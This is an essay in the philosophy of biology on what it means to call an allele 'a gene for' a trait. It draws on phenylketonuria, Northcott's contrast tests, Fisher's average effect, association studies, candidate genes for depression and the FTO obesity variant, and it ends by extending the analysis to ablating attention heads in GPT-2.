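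This is a good argument against telling biologists to think only about genes. But Lewontin and Dunn looked at groups because a simpler explanation had failed to predict the frequency of *t*, so Williams's advice would have led to the same search. The way biologists found a cause also doesn't determine whether an allele's success depends on it.

Three of Lloyd's students and colleagues, Matthew Dunn, Jennifer Cianciolo and Costas Mannouris, wrote the part of the rejoinder about dividing up causes. They say that the two models would differ in an interesting way if they represented different causes, for example by giving different fitnesses to S beside A and to the pair AS. Since the models give the same fitness, they contain the same information about causes with the boundary in a different place. They accept that this is more than a change of labels, because the genotype model draws no boundary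 between the two alleles, but they consider the difference too weak to give biologists a real choice between theories.

An effect that depends on other genes may be too weak a basis for a rival theory of evolution, but calling something "a gene for" a trait requires less. Lloyd and Waters would make the same predictions about replacing an A with an S in a child with AA or in a child with AS. In a malarial region, S is a gene for a better chance of survival when the other allele is A, and for a much worse chance when the other allele is S. In both cases, the alternative to S is A.

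## Who chooses the alternative allele and the standard environment

Whether the sickle-cell allele helps or harms a child depends on its partner allele, and biologists can say exactly how. But people who talk about genes for traits usually leave such conditions out and expect listeners to assume normal ones. Phenylketonuria shows how hard it can be to say what is normal. People with this disease have two defective copies of the gene for phenylalanine hydroxylase, so they can't properly break down phenylalanine, which is part of dietary protein. They develop severe intellectual disability on an ordinary diet, but not on one with very little phenylalanine. The alleles are the same on both diets, so whether they are "for" intellectual disability depends on which diet a geneticist has in mind.

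Sterelny and Kitcher would ask which diet belongs to a standard environment. The ordinary diet is far more common among people in general, but in countries that test every newborn, nearly everyone with these alleles eats the restricted diet. Which diet is most common therefore depends on whom we count. We could instead define the standard diet as the one an affected child *ought* to get, but that is a judgement about medical care. Orgogozo and colleagues warn that the phrase "all other things being equal" can hide conditions like these, including a country's medical practices.

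### Northcott's two tests

The philosopher Robert Northcott argues in *Genetic traits and causal explanation* that a claim that a trait is genetic is incomplete until someone supplies two contrasts. The first is a trait that the organism might have had instead. The second is a change to the organism's history that might have produced this other trait, either a different genome at conception or a different event later. He counts everything in the history apart from the original genome as environment, and he doesn't look for a standard environment.

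He then gives a test for each kind of change:

- If the change is to the genome, the trait is genetic when the organism would then have had the contrast trait.
- If the change is to the environment, the trait is genetic when the organism would *not* then have had the contrast trait.

In his notation, T\* is the contrast trait, G\* is the history with a different genome, E\* is the history with a different environment, and T(...) is the trait that a history produces. A trait is genetic if it passes the first test, T(G\*) = T\*, which means that genes made the difference, or the second, T(E\*) ≠ T\*, which means that the environment did not.

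Both tests keep history fixed up to the moment of the change and then let events take their course. If a child with a more athletic genome would have sought out more training, the extra training counts as an effect of the genome. Under Haig's definition, extra lessons that a child gets because of an allele likewise count as an effect of the allele.

Northcott defines a genetic *trait*, but his first test also works for "a gene for a trait" if the imagined genome differs from the real one at only one locus. The table applies his tests to two children who each have two defective copies of the gene for phenylalanine hydroxylase.

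| The child | The contrast | Imagined change | What would have happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, on an ordinary diet | Normal development | One copy of the gene works | Normal development | Genetic |
| Disabled, on an ordinary diet | Normal development | Restricted diet from birth | Normal development | Not genetic |
| Disabled, on an ordinary diet | Normal development | A different school | Disability | Genetic |
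| Developing normally, on a restricted diet | Disability | Ordinary diet from birth | Disability | Not genetic |

The first two rows contain opposite verdicts on one child's disability, and Northcott accepts both. Before doctors knew about the diet, no environmental change that anyone considered would have prevented the disability, so phenylketonuria was simply a genetic disease. The discovery of the diet gave people another alternative to consider without changing the alleles or how they work, and Northcott thinks the disease's status has been ambiguous ever since.

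Northcott's main example is his own legs. If someone asks why he has two legs rather than one, the answer seems to be his genes. If someone asks why his legs are bent rather than straight, the answer is a childhood accident that left one of them slightly bent. The legs are the same in both cases. Northcott concludes that no trait is genetic always and everywhere, and that there may be no fact about whether a trait is genetic until someone specifies the contrasts.

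The example shows that naming the other trait isn't enough. Northcott calls having two legs rather than one a paradigm of a genetic trait, but many people with one leg lost the other through injury or disease. If his accident had been much worse, he might have had one leg too. His having two legs is not genetic by his second test when the comparison is with that worse accident. It is also hard to think of a human genome that would have given him exactly one leg.

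Northcott discusses a similar problem with thalidomide, which can prevent a baby's feet from developing. People normally call having two feet a genetic trait, but once someone mentions thalidomide, they may say that humans only have a natural *tendency* to develop two feet. He explains this as a switch from a trait to a disposition, which is what a genome would produce in a particular environment. People make the same switch when they talk about Mozart, who at fourteen wrote a difficult six-part motet in less than 45 minutes. Most people couldn't have done this even with his upbringing, but Mozart couldn't have done it without years of intensive training from his father. So people say that he was born with a talent, not that he was born able to write motets. Similarly, we can say that a child with phenylketonuria has a genetic disposition to become disabled *on an ordinary diet*. The advantage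 of this wording is that it includes the diet.

The third row of the table shows a more serious weakness in the second test. Changing the child's school would not have prevented the disability, so the test classes the disability as genetic. That happens to be reasonable here, but the test gives the same result whenever the imagined change is irrelevant. Northcott's leg would still be bent if he had eaten a different breakfast cereal as a child, so the test classes the bend as genetic relative to that change. He would reply that nobody who asks about his leg has breakfast cereal in mind, and his definition does require the change to be one that matters in the conversation. But then the second test gives sensible results only if people already know which environmental changes are worth considering. The first test avoids this problem because, like Sturtevant's reading, it requires the change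 in the genome to make a difference.

### The red-haired children

Jencks's imaginary country, which bars red-haired children from school, is a harder case for the first test. Suppose a red-haired girl there can't read. If she had been conceived with alleles for brown hair, she would have gone to school and learned to read. Her illiteracy is therefore genetic by the first test, although most people would blame the ban.

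Northcott replies that every account faces this problem, since a definition based on statistical correlation would also give genes a large role here. He adds that the red-hair alleles are among the causes of the girl's illiteracy, because they lead to her exclusion from school. The ban is another cause, and nothing about causation itself makes it the better one to mention. John Stuart Mill raised this general problem in the nineteenth century. A forest fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a dropped cigarette, but people say the cigarette caused it.

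In Northcott's view, we single out the ban because we think it is wrong, and perhaps also because someone could lift it. He cites the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe, who argued in 2009 that such judgements regularly affect what people call a cause. In one of their examples, a university department keeps pens for its administrators, and a professor takes one although she isn't supposed to. When the pens run out, people say the professor caused the shortage. Northcott says that if such judgements are part of what "cause" means, he might adjust his definition to pick out the ban and leave out the alleles.

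The definition may not need to change. If the imagined change is that the country lets red-haired children go to school, the girl would have learned to read, and by the second test her illiteracy is not genetic. So the definition already lets people say what they want about the ban, though it also allows the other comparison.

This matters because people draw practical conclusions from the word "genetic". Northcott says that calling a trait genetic indicates which interventions would work, and that calling a disease genetic implies that the parents' care is not to blame. A minister in Jencks's country could say that illiteracy among red-haired children is genetic because children with other alleles learn to read. Listeners would probably conclude that schooling wouldn't help. The minister's comparison between alleles is correct, but it doesn't show whether schooling would help.

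### Choosing a comparison and answering it

In 1999 the philosopher Lisa Gannett argued that people who call a disease genetic always have partly practical reasons for singling out genes. She said such a claim is relative to a background of other causes, a population, and what people know at the time. For example, whether phenylketonuria counts as genetic depends on diet, differs between countries, and changed when doctors discovered a treatment. Gannett concluded that people call more and more conditions genetic because scientists have become better at manipulating genes, not because they have a better theory of how traits arise.

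A speaker chooses which comparison to make, but not whether the difference turns out to be genetic. Northcott illustrates this with his height. Suppose he is taller than a neighbour who grew up in a poor family. If the neighbour would have been no taller with Northcott's upbringing, then Northcott's extra height is genetic. Suppose he is also taller than his father, who ate less well as a child but would have grown just as tall on a better diet. Compared with his father, his extra height is not genetic. Northcott chooses between these comparisons according to his interests, but his interests don't affect how tall either man would have been with a different upbringing.

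The same is true of more controversial claims. Someone who says that a man's criminality is genetic may mean that a person with a different genome would not have committed crimes after the same upbringing. This is a causal claim that can be false, but it is still vague, because some different genomes might have made no difference and others might have made him worse. Northcott accepts that a claim about what would have happened can be vague, which makes the claim that a trait is genetic equally vague. A geneticist can remove much of this vagueness by naming an alternative allele.

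*Explanation and Causation in Genetics* points out that an explanation of a difference can be complete even if it mentions only one factor. If two children eat the same ordinary diet and only one has two defective copies of the gene, the alleles can fully explain why only that child is disabled.

Northcott's evidence for his definition is that changing the contrasts changes judgements about whether a trait is genetic. He admits that nobody has a general method for identifying which contrasts a speaker intends. He also relies on his own judgement about examples such as height and middle-aged men's bellies, rather than on a survey of how geneticists or other people use the word. So he makes a good case that "genetic" *can* be used this way, but a weaker case that most people do use it this way.

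### Variation in a real population

Several philosophers have tried to limit the choice of comparison by something other than a speaker's interests. In *Causes that Make a Difference*, Waters (2007) proposed using the differences that actually exist in a population. He was arguing against causal parity and wanted to show that biologists have better reasons than habit or bias for treating genes as causes and the rest of the cell as background.

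He called a factor *the* actual difference maker for a trait in a population if it meets four conditions:

1. The factor is a cause of the trait.
2. The trait varies in the population.
3. The factor's causal relationship with the trait holds across the other conditions that vary there.
4. Variation in the factor fully accounts for variation in the trait.

The fourth condition means that individuals with the same value of the factor have the same trait, that giving everyone the same value would remove the differences in the trait, and that doing this with any other factor would change nothing. If several factors contribute to the variation, each can be *an* actual difference maker. Waters used the term "potential difference makers" for causes that could make a difference but don't in the population.

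In Morgan's purple-eye cross, the pair of alleles at the *purple* locus is the actual difference maker for eye colour. The cross also determines the alternative to *pr*, because + is the only other allele these flies carry at that locus. The many other loci that a fly needs for red eyes are only potential difference makers, since every fly in the cross has working alleles at them. Counting only actual difference makers rules out many comparisons that Haig would allow, including any with a hypothetical allele.

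What makes the difference also depends on the population chosen. Among children who all eat an ordinary diet, alleles of the gene for phenylalanine hydroxylase make the actual difference between those who have phenylketonuria's symptoms and those who don't. Among children who all have two defective copies, some of whom get the restricted diet, the diet makes the difference. In a country where every affected child gets the diet and develops normally, neither does, because the children no longer differ in symptoms. Doctors there still need to know what would happen if a child stopped following the diet.

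Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, objected that choosing a population also limits which causes can explain the effect. Waters had admitted that biologists' interests determine which effect they study, but said that the causes of that effect were then a matter of fact. Northcott's counterexample was a fly population in which eye colour depends both on an allele that varies and on a protein that every fly has. Removing the protein would also change the flies' eyes, but it can't be an actual difference maker because no fly in the population lacks it. A biologist who chooses this population has therefore already excluded the protein as a possible answer. Northcott is right, and this undermines the claim that Waters's distinction between causes is independent of anyone's interests. The objection matters less when actual difference making is used as a rule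 for making claims about genes, because a geneticist who names a population can no longer pick whichever alternative allele gives the most impressive result.

Marcel Weber (2017) raised a different worry in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*. Some cells make only one kind of protein. The cells that develop into red blood cells, for example, make only haemoglobin. Because the proteins in these cells don't vary, the genes can't be actual difference makers for those proteins, but biologists describe what the genes do in the same way as in any other cell. Waters could reply that biologists would never have given genes a special role if all cells were like this. Weber thinks an account should also cover a single case like this one, so he considers variation that *could* occur.

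### Changes that could happen in nature

Allowing every possible change lets in too much. Weber shows this with how cells make proteins. A cell copies a gene into a molecule called messenger RNA, then builds a protein by reading the copy three letters at a time. Small molecules called transfer RNAs bring the protein's building blocks, and different transfer RNAs match different three-letter words. Biologists say that the gene and the messenger RNA determine the order of the building blocks, and that the transfer RNAs are just part of the machinery.

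Suppose an experimenter could keep the messenger RNA the same but put a protein's amino acids in any order, by switching the transfer RNAs at every step to bring the amino acid she wanted. If every imaginable change counts, the transfer RNAs control the order about as precisely as the gene does.

Weber excludes this by requiring interventions to be *biologically normal*. Natural processes, such as spontaneous mutation, must be able to produce the same change, and the organism must be able to survive it. Many gene mutations meet both conditions. Permanently altering what the transfer RNAs carry would usually fail the second, because it would spoil the cell's other proteins too. Altering what they carry only while one protein is being made would avoid that, but Weber sees no way for this to happen naturally.

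Weber's rule has an advantage over Waters's because an alternative allele can qualify before anyone has found it in a population. A geneticist can say what a normal allele is for by comparing it with a mutation that could easily occur, as Sterelny and Kitcher's feasible variants also allow. But lethal mutations, which happen naturally, fail the second condition because the organism dies, even though biologists learn a lot from them. Weber treats them as exceptions and asks us to imagine that something else supplies the lost function.

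The rule also leaves most of the choice open. At the *white* locus, an allele that gives orange eyes and a broken one that gives white eyes are both natural, and flies survive with either, so Weber's conditions don't determine which one a geneticist should compare with the wild type. They also don't help with phenylketonuria. Weber wrote them with genetic changes in mind, and it is unclear whether natural processes could bring about a diet that doctors prescribe. But it would be strange if the answer decided whether the diet was a relevant alternative for a sick child.

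The philosopher Janella Baxter objected in 2019 that geneticists often make biologically abnormal changes in the laboratory, and that these can be useful and explanatory. The experiment that gave flies extra eyes supports her, since researchers learned more about *eyeless* from it than they had from the small-eyed mutants. Weber's rule may describe which changes matter for understanding how organisms stay alive, but researchers have other aims too.

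### Stability and fine control

In *Causation in Biology* (2009), James Woodward suggested comparing causal relationships by properties such as stability, without declaring some changes normal and others not. A relationship is *stable* if it continues to hold when background conditions change. Alleles for red hair produce red hair in any ordinary country, but they prevent a child from learning to read only where schools turn red-haired children away. This difference in stability is a reason to call them alleles for red hair rather than for illiteracy, even if we don't judge the schools' policy unjust.

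In phenylketonuria, two defective copies of the gene leave a person unable to break down phenylalanine properly whatever their diet, but lead to disability only on a normal diet. The alleles' link with the chemical problem is therefore more stable than their link with disability, though the second link is just as real and is the one parents care about. Stability is a matter of degree, and someone still has to decide which background conditions to consider. A relationship that holds in every country today might have failed everywhere a thousand years ago, as the one between Dawkins's gene and reading would have.

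Woodward also discusses *specificity*, one form of which is fine-grained control. A dimmer gives finer control over a lamp than a switch, because it has many settings and nearly every one gives a different brightness. In Woodward's definition, which Weber quotes, a specific cause has many possible states, each state leads reliably to one state of the effect, and not too many of them lead to the same one. Genes are highly specific by this measure when the effect is a protein, because a cell could make an enormous number of different proteins from different DNA sequences. The match isn't perfect, because several three-letter DNA sequences can code for the same amino acid.

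For traits further from the DNA, however, *Causal selection in context* (2025) gives several examples where biologists single out a cause that lacks fine control, or where something other than a gene has it. When the ecologists Nancy Schoeppner and Rick Relyea raised wood frog tadpoles with increasing exposure to predators, the tadpoles' body measurements changed in small steps too, so predators had the kind of control over body size that philosophers had credited to DNA.

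The paper's best example is phenylketonuria. The severity of symptoms varies by fine degrees with how much phenylalanine a patient eats, while differences between the defective alleles predict it less well. By the standard of fine control, diet is the better cause to mention, yet doctors and textbooks call phenylketonuria a genetic disease.

The two descriptions differ because they concern different groups of people. Among patients, diet has fine control over symptoms. In the population as a whole, most people can eat ordinary amounts of phenylalanine without harm, and patients differ from everyone else in their alleles. A doctor classifying the disease compares patients with other people, while a doctor adjusting a patient's meals compares that patient on one diet with the same patient on another. We can't use fine control to choose between these comparisons, because how much control diet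 has depends on whose diet we consider.

A gene can also be "for a trait" in Sturtevant's sense without giving fine control over that trait. In the purple-eye cross, the locus works as a switch, with two alleles producing two eye colours, and that is enough to make *pr* an allele for purple eyes.

The philosopher Lauren Ross has proposed that scientists choose a goal, such as controlling a disease, and the facts about causes then determine which ones would help them achieve it. *Causal selection in context* accepts that both interests and facts about causes matter, but denies that scientists settle the goal first, because what they try to explain depends partly on what their tools allow them to change. The paper cites Helen Longino's study of research on human behaviour, which found that researchers tend to take up the questions and results of others who use the same methods. Researchers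 with good tools for altering genes will therefore ask questions they can answer by altering genes.

If so, philosophers who study successful explanations in biology to learn which causes are best have a biased sample, because they can't examine explanations that nobody has looked for. The explanations biologists do have may still be right, since a comparison between two alleles can be accurate whatever led someone to make it. But the argument is a reason for caution when someone calls a trait genetic because no change in the environment is known to affect it. People could have said the same of phenylketonuria before anyone tried the restricted diet.

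## What a measured genetic effect compares when many genes are involved

Phenylketonuria depends on a single locus, so a geneticist can easily name the alternative allele even when it is hard to say which diet is normal. Height, body weight and depression vary with thousands of loci, nearly all with small effects. Researchers can't breed people as Morgan bred flies, so they compare many people who already differ in their alleles and in many other ways. The effect they report for an allele is an average across these people, and it may not match the allele's effect in any one of them.

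### Fisher's average effect

As Haig notes, the statistician Ronald Fisher (1941) defined this average, the average effect of an allele, as the partial regression of a trait on the allele's presence or absence. Regression finds the straight line that best fits a set of points. If a researcher plots people's heights against the number of copies of an allele they carry (0, 1 or 2), the slope of the line is the average difference in height that goes with one more copy. "Partial" means the calculation also accounts for other factors, such as alleles at other loci.

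With one locus and two alleles, we can work out the slope by hand. Let allele A₁ have frequency *p* and allele A₂ have frequency *q*, so that *p* + *q* = 1. We measure the trait from the midpoint between the values for people with two copies of A₁ and people with two copies of A₂, so the first group has the value *a* and the second has −*a*. People with one copy of each have the value *d*. If *d* is zero, each copy of A₁ adds the same amount. If *d* equals *a*, A₁ is completely dominant.

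Now replace one copy of A₂ with A₁. If the partner allele is A₂, the person's value goes from −*a* to *d*, a gain of *a* + *d*. If the partner is A₁, the value goes from *d* to *a*, a gain of *a* − *d*. Under random mating, the partner is A₂ with probability *q* and A₁ with probability *p*, so the average gain is

*q*(*a* + *d*) + *p*(*a* − *d*) = *a* + *d*(*q* − *p*).

The regression line has the same slope. A regression slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. Under random mating, the number of copies of A₁ has a variance of 2*pq*, and its covariance with the trait is 2*pq* × [*a* + *d*(*q* − *p*)]. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives *a* + *d*(*q* − *p*).

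Suppose people with one or two copies of A₁ have a value of 10, and people with two copies of A₂ have 0. The midpoint is 5, so *a* and *d* are both 5, and the formula reduces to 10*q*. The average effect therefore depends on how common the recessive allele A₂ is.

| Frequency of A₂ | Share of swaps that change the trait | Change when they do | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 10 | 9 |
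| 0.5 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10 | 1 |

Each swap adds 10 if the partner is A₂ and nothing if the partner is A₁, so effects of 9 and 1 are averages over many swaps. A researcher who measured an average of 9 in one country and 1 in another might think that the allele works differently in the two places, when the only difference is how often the partner is A₂. Averages of this kind also made the sickle-cell allele look helpful when rare and harmful when common.

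If a locus has more than two alleles, the alternative can be an average too. Haig points out that biologists often measure a gene's effects against the average for all its alternatives in the population. In a hypothetical example, each copy of the allele at a fly's *white* locus adds a fixed amount of pigment: 10 units for the red-eye allele, 6 for the orange one and 0 for the broken one. If the other alleles in the population were half orange and half broken, their average would be 3 units, and the red-eye allele's measured effect would be 7. If nine in ten were orange, the average would be 5.4 and the effect would be 4.6. No allele in this example adds 3 or 5.4 units, so neither comparison matches a swap that a breeder could make.

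The average effect depends on the environment in the same way. Suppose an allele adds 4 points to a trait in one environment and subtracts 2 in another. If a third of people live in the first environment, and the allele is equally common in both, its average effect is ⅓ × 4 − ⅔ × 2, which is zero. A study of the whole population would find no average effect, although swapping the allele would change the trait in every person. If half the people lived in the first environment, the average effect would be +1.

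### Association studies and comparisons of relatives

A genome-wide association study fits a line like Fisher's at millions of places in the genome, one at a time. Researchers read hundreds of thousands of variants from each person's DNA with a cheap chip. Only a few combinations of variants are common within any short stretch of DNA, so a computer can predict about 8 million variants from those on the chip, according to the National Elf Service, a website that explains mental health research. With so many tests, chance alone would produce hundreds of thousands of associations at the usual threshold of one in twenty. Researchers therefore usually count an association only if chance would produce one that strong fewer than five times in 100 million.

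This threshold reduces false findings due to chance, but not those that arise when an allele is more common in people who differ for another reason. Suppose an allele has no effect on height, and two towns of equal size differ in how common it is. In the first, people average 175 cm because they ate well as children, and the allele has a frequency of 0.8. In the second, they average 170 cm and the frequency is 0.2. If a study combines the towns, 80 per cent of the allele's copies come from the taller town, so the average height associated with a copy is 174 cm, compared with 171 cm for the alternative allele. The study would find a difference of 3 cm, although swapping the alleles would not change anyone's height.

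Corrections for ancestry can fail. Tang, Cabreros and Storey (2026), in *Identifying Causal Genotype–Phenotype Relationships for Population-Sampled Parent–Child Trios*, simulated a trait in which a non-genetic influence was correlated with some variants that don't affect the trait. Both ordinary regression and a more advanced method that accounts for population structure found too many false associations.

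Comparing relatives avoids this problem. As in the purple-eye cross, a parent with two different alleles at a locus is equally likely to pass on either. The child inherits the allele before anything in the child's life could affect the trait. In a 1951 lecture that Tang and colleagues quote, Fisher said that the genotypes possible from one mating were "beautifully randomized by the meiotic process". Meiosis is the cell division that makes eggs and sperm. If one child gets A₁ from her father and her brother gets A₂, they are like two patients assigned to different treatments by a coin toss.

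The comparison also removes effects that reach a child through the parents' behaviour. Suppose an allele makes parents read to their children more. An association study would link the allele to children's reading, since children with the allele tend to have parents with it. But a father with one copy of the allele reads as much to the children who inherit it as to those who don't, so comparing his children leaves this effect out.

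Tang and colleagues use this lottery to define a causal effect. For each child and each parent, they consider two potential outcomes. *Y*(1) is the trait the child would develop after receiving allele 1 from that parent, and *Y*(0) is the trait after receiving allele 0. Only one of these happens. The *average causal effect* of the transmitted allele is E[*Y*(1)] − E[*Y*(0)], where E means the average over the population. An association study instead measures the average difference in the trait between children who actually received allele 1 and those who received allele 0. In the two towns, that difference is 3 cm and the average causal effect is zero.

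The transmission mean test needs only the DNA of a child and both parents, plus a measurement of the child's trait. It compares children who got allele 1 from a parent carrying both alleles with children who got allele 0 from such a parent. It excludes parents with two identical alleles because they always pass on the same one. In simulations with 5,000 families, the estimates centred on the true value even when population structure also affected the trait.

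Putting the values −*a*, *d* and *a* into their formula for the average causal effect again gives *a* + *d*(*q* − *p*), where *p* and *q* are now the frequencies of the alleles that come from the other parent. So Fisher's slope is a causal effect under random mating and without confounding. When those conditions fail, researchers can estimate the causal effect by comparing relatives. This effect is still an average over the alleles from the other parent. It is also the effect of inheriting one copy from one parent, which Tang and colleagues distinguish from the effect of editing a child's genome.

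Their model assumes that each genotype adds the same amount in everyone. When effects vary, a family study can give a different average from the one for the whole population, because it relies on the random inheritance of alleles from parents who carry both, and these parents may be more common in one environment than in another. Suppose a third of families live in an environment where the allele adds 4 points and the rest live in one where it takes away 2, so the average effect in the population is zero. If the two alleles are equally common in the first environment, half the parents there carry both. If one allele has a frequency of 0.1 in the second, only 18 per cent of parents there carry both. About 58 per cent of all the parents who carry both alleles then live in the first environment, and a family study would find an average effect of about +1.5.

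Parents pass on long stretches of chromosome, so a child who inherits one variant usually inherits its neighbours as well. Tang and colleagues say that a variant with no effect on a trait is in "causal linkage" with it if it is inherited along with a variant that affects the trait. A family study can therefore show that a stretch of DNA affects a trait without showing which variants in it are responsible.

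### The candidate genes for depression

Before researchers could afford to scan whole genomes, they tested genes that seemed likely to matter. For depression, an obvious choice was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that many antidepressants block. *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a 2014 review, reports that researchers had tested almost 200 genes this way, but few groups' results agreed. When others pooled the results for 26 of the genes, seven passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.05).

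One possible explanation was that the effects depended on the environment. In 2003, Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people who carried the short version of 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA next to the serotonin transporter gene. If so, studies that didn't account for stress could easily produce different results, because the average effect would depend on how many participants had been under stress. The paper became one of the most cited in psychiatric genetics.

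Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, tested both ideas on a much larger scale, with samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found 18 genes that researchers had studied for depression at least ten times. For 16 of these genes, they could identify one variant that had received most of the attention. They preregistered their main analyses, and tested whether these variants were associated with up to eight measures of depression, including diagnosis, severity and number of episodes. They also tested whether the variants mattered more for people who had suffered childhood abuse, adult trauma or poverty.

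Only one variant passed the study's deliberately lenient threshold. Each copy lowered the score for current severity by 1.7 per cent, and one such result is not surprising after more than 100 tests. No variant's effect depended on trauma or poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

In the same data, people who reported childhood abuse had 1.66 times the odds of a depression diagnosis, so the questionnaires were good enough to detect a known cause. This counts against the argument, made by defenders of candidate genes, that big studies measure depression and stress too crudely. Border and colleagues also simulated much worse measurements, with coin tosses deciding half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma. Their study would still almost certainly have detected effects of the size that a study of 1,000 people has an even chance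 of finding.

Caspi and colleagues predicted an effect in a specific environment, and it did not appear there. The allele could still help some people and harm others depending on something nobody measured, but the same could be said of any failed claim about a gene, so that possibility gives no reason to believe this one.

These results are compatible with a genetic influence on depression. Twin studies attribute about 37 per cent of the variation in depression to genetic differences. In the University of Colorado Boulder press release *Do depression genes exist?* (2019), Matthew Keller, the study's senior author, said that many variants influence depression, each with a tiny effect. In a large genome-wide study, each copy of the variant with the strongest association multiplied the odds of depression by 1.044. One copy would raise a 15 per cent risk to about 15.6 per cent. Detecting such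 an effect reliably takes about 34,000 people, whereas studies of candidate genes and environments in the 2000s had a median sample of 345.

Later work supports this. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* (2023) tested genes from a different signalling system in the brain and also found only very small effects. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026), a review of whether exercise changes the effects of such genes, notes that genome-wide studies have linked dozens to hundreds of loci to depression. It describes a large, reliable interaction between exercise and a single common variant as possible but unlikely.

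### The obesity variant in *FTO*

Even when an association is strong and other researchers confirm it, the gene the locus is named after may not be responsible. The strongest common genetic association with obesity lies inside the gene *FTO* ("fat mass and obesity-associated"). In Europeans, this region has 89 common variants that people nearly always inherit together, spread over about 47,000 letters of DNA. They lie in parts of the gene that cells cut out before making the protein, and none of them changes the protein.

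Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015), in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, looked for the variant responsible and the genes it acts on. They grew fat-cell precursors from 100 healthy Europeans of normal weight, 52 with two copies of the version associated with obesity and 48 with two copies of the other version. Eight genes in the surrounding region were plausible targets, but only two, *IRX3* and *IRX5*, were more active in cells with the obesity-associated version. *IRX5* lies more than a million DNA letters from the variants.

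The difference traces to one letter of DNA. With a T at this position, the protein ARID5B can attach and limit the activity of a nearby stretch of DNA that boosts the genes *IRX3* and *IRX5*. With a C, the protein can't attach, and the activity of both genes roughly doubles early in fat cell development. The cells then tend to store fat instead of burning it for heat, and produce only a fifth as much heat.

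The best evidence came when Claussnitzer and colleagues took cells from a patient with the obesity version and edited the C to a T. This turned *IRX3* and *IRX5* down again and increased heat production sevenfold. This is Sturtevant's comparison, since the edited and unedited cells had the same other genes and the same surroundings. The edit also separated the effect of one variant from that of 88 neighbours, which neither an association study nor a family study could easily have done. But the experiment measured heat production in cells, and nobody has tested whether the same edit would make a person lose weight. The evidence for an effect on the whole body comes from mice in which the researchers blocked *Irx3* in fat tissue. These mice weighed less and burned more energy without eating less or moving more.

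So the C allele is "for" lower heat production in these cells, compared with the T allele, but the FTO protein doesn't seem to cause the difference. In Moss's terms, researchers had found a gene-P for obesity and assumed it was the gene-D that contained it.

The assumption was understandable, because the FTO protein does affect body fat. *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression* (2016) describes experiments where mice with less Fto had less fat, even when they ate as much as other mice or more. Those experiments compare a normal amount of the protein with a reduced amount, whereas the human association compares people with a C and people with a T, who make the same FTO protein. *FTO* can therefore affect body fat without explaining the difference between people with a C and people with a T.

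Later research has mostly supported *IRX3* and *IRX5* as the targets. *Complete re-sequencing of a 2Mb topological domain encompassing the FTO/IRXB genes* (2015) reports a second region associated with body mass near *IRX5*, within the stretch of DNA that contacts *IRX3*. *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* (2022) calls *FTO* a bystander and warns that the gene nearest to an associated variant is often the wrong one. It is less clear which tissue matters most. Claussnitzer and colleagues emphasised fat, while *Irx3 and Irx5* (2021) examines what the two genes do in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that helps control appetite. Both tissues could matter, because one variant can act in several.

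### From single alleles to polygenic scores

In a 2021 review of what "cause" means in genetics, the philosopher Kate Lynch distinguished traits that depend on one gene from traits that depend on many. *Could interventions on physical activity mitigate genomic liability for obesity?* (Herle, Pickles and colleagues, 2023) draws on this distinction. A change in the gene behind a single-gene trait alters a protein, which alters the trait. When a trait depends on many genes, each variant contributes a little and usually affects other traits too.

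Herle and colleagues use this to decide which genetic claims meet a strict standard for causes, which requires that someone could intervene on the cause and that it has a specific effect. They think claims about single-gene traits can meet this standard, now that researchers can edit genes. An allele for phenylketonuria meets it. They doubt the same is true of a *polygenic score*, which adds up the estimated effects of many variants to predict a trait such as body mass.

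Obesity depends on many genes, yet researchers could edit one DNA letter in *FTO* and measure what happened. This suggests that a claim about a gene for a trait can hold even when many genes affect the trait, as long as it names one allele, its alternative and the outcome. If the strongest variant for depression is a cause, it is a gene for depression in Sturtevant's sense, even though it raises a 15 per cent risk by only about half a percentage point. Hundreds of other variants would qualify equally.

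Many different genotypes can produce the same polygenic score. If ten loci each add either one point or none, there are 252 ways to score exactly five, and a real score may combine thousands of variants. "If this child had a lower score" could therefore describe a vast number of alternative genomes rather than one, with different effects on the rest of the child's body.

Herle and colleagues respond by estimating the effect of an intervention that someone could carry out. They divided children in two British studies into five groups by their polygenic scores for body mass index, a measure of weight relative to height. In one study, with 2,575 children, the highest group's average index at age 11 was 2.69 points above the lowest group's, after adjustment for factors such as the mother's education and weight. They estimated that this gap would shrink to 2.36 points if the highest group became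 as physically active as the lowest. In the other study, with 3,347 children, they estimated that the same change would reduce the gap at age 14 from 3.34 points to 2.90.

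## Saying that an attention head or feature is for a behaviour

Claussnitzer and colleagues had to edit living cells to change one letter of DNA while keeping everything else the same. This kind of swap is easy in a neural network. Researchers can run the network twice on the same text and overwrite one component's activity in the second run. Any difference in the output must come from that change, so the results aren't confounded in the way association studies can be.

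A locus has a limited number of alleles, but researchers can replace a component's activity, which is a list of numbers, with any other list. They therefore have to choose the alternative themselves, and "this head is for copying names" can be true with one choice and false with another.

### How researchers test the claim

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. To test whether a head is for this behaviour, a researcher has to choose four things:

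1. a set of prompts
2. a component, such as one head at one position in the text
3. a replacement value for the component's activity
4. a measure of the output

An ablation can also fail to isolate the head it targets. Each head adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later layers read. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) points out that GPT-2 mixes the outputs of a layer's heads just before this step. Overwriting part of the mixture therefore changes part of every head's contribution without removing any head.

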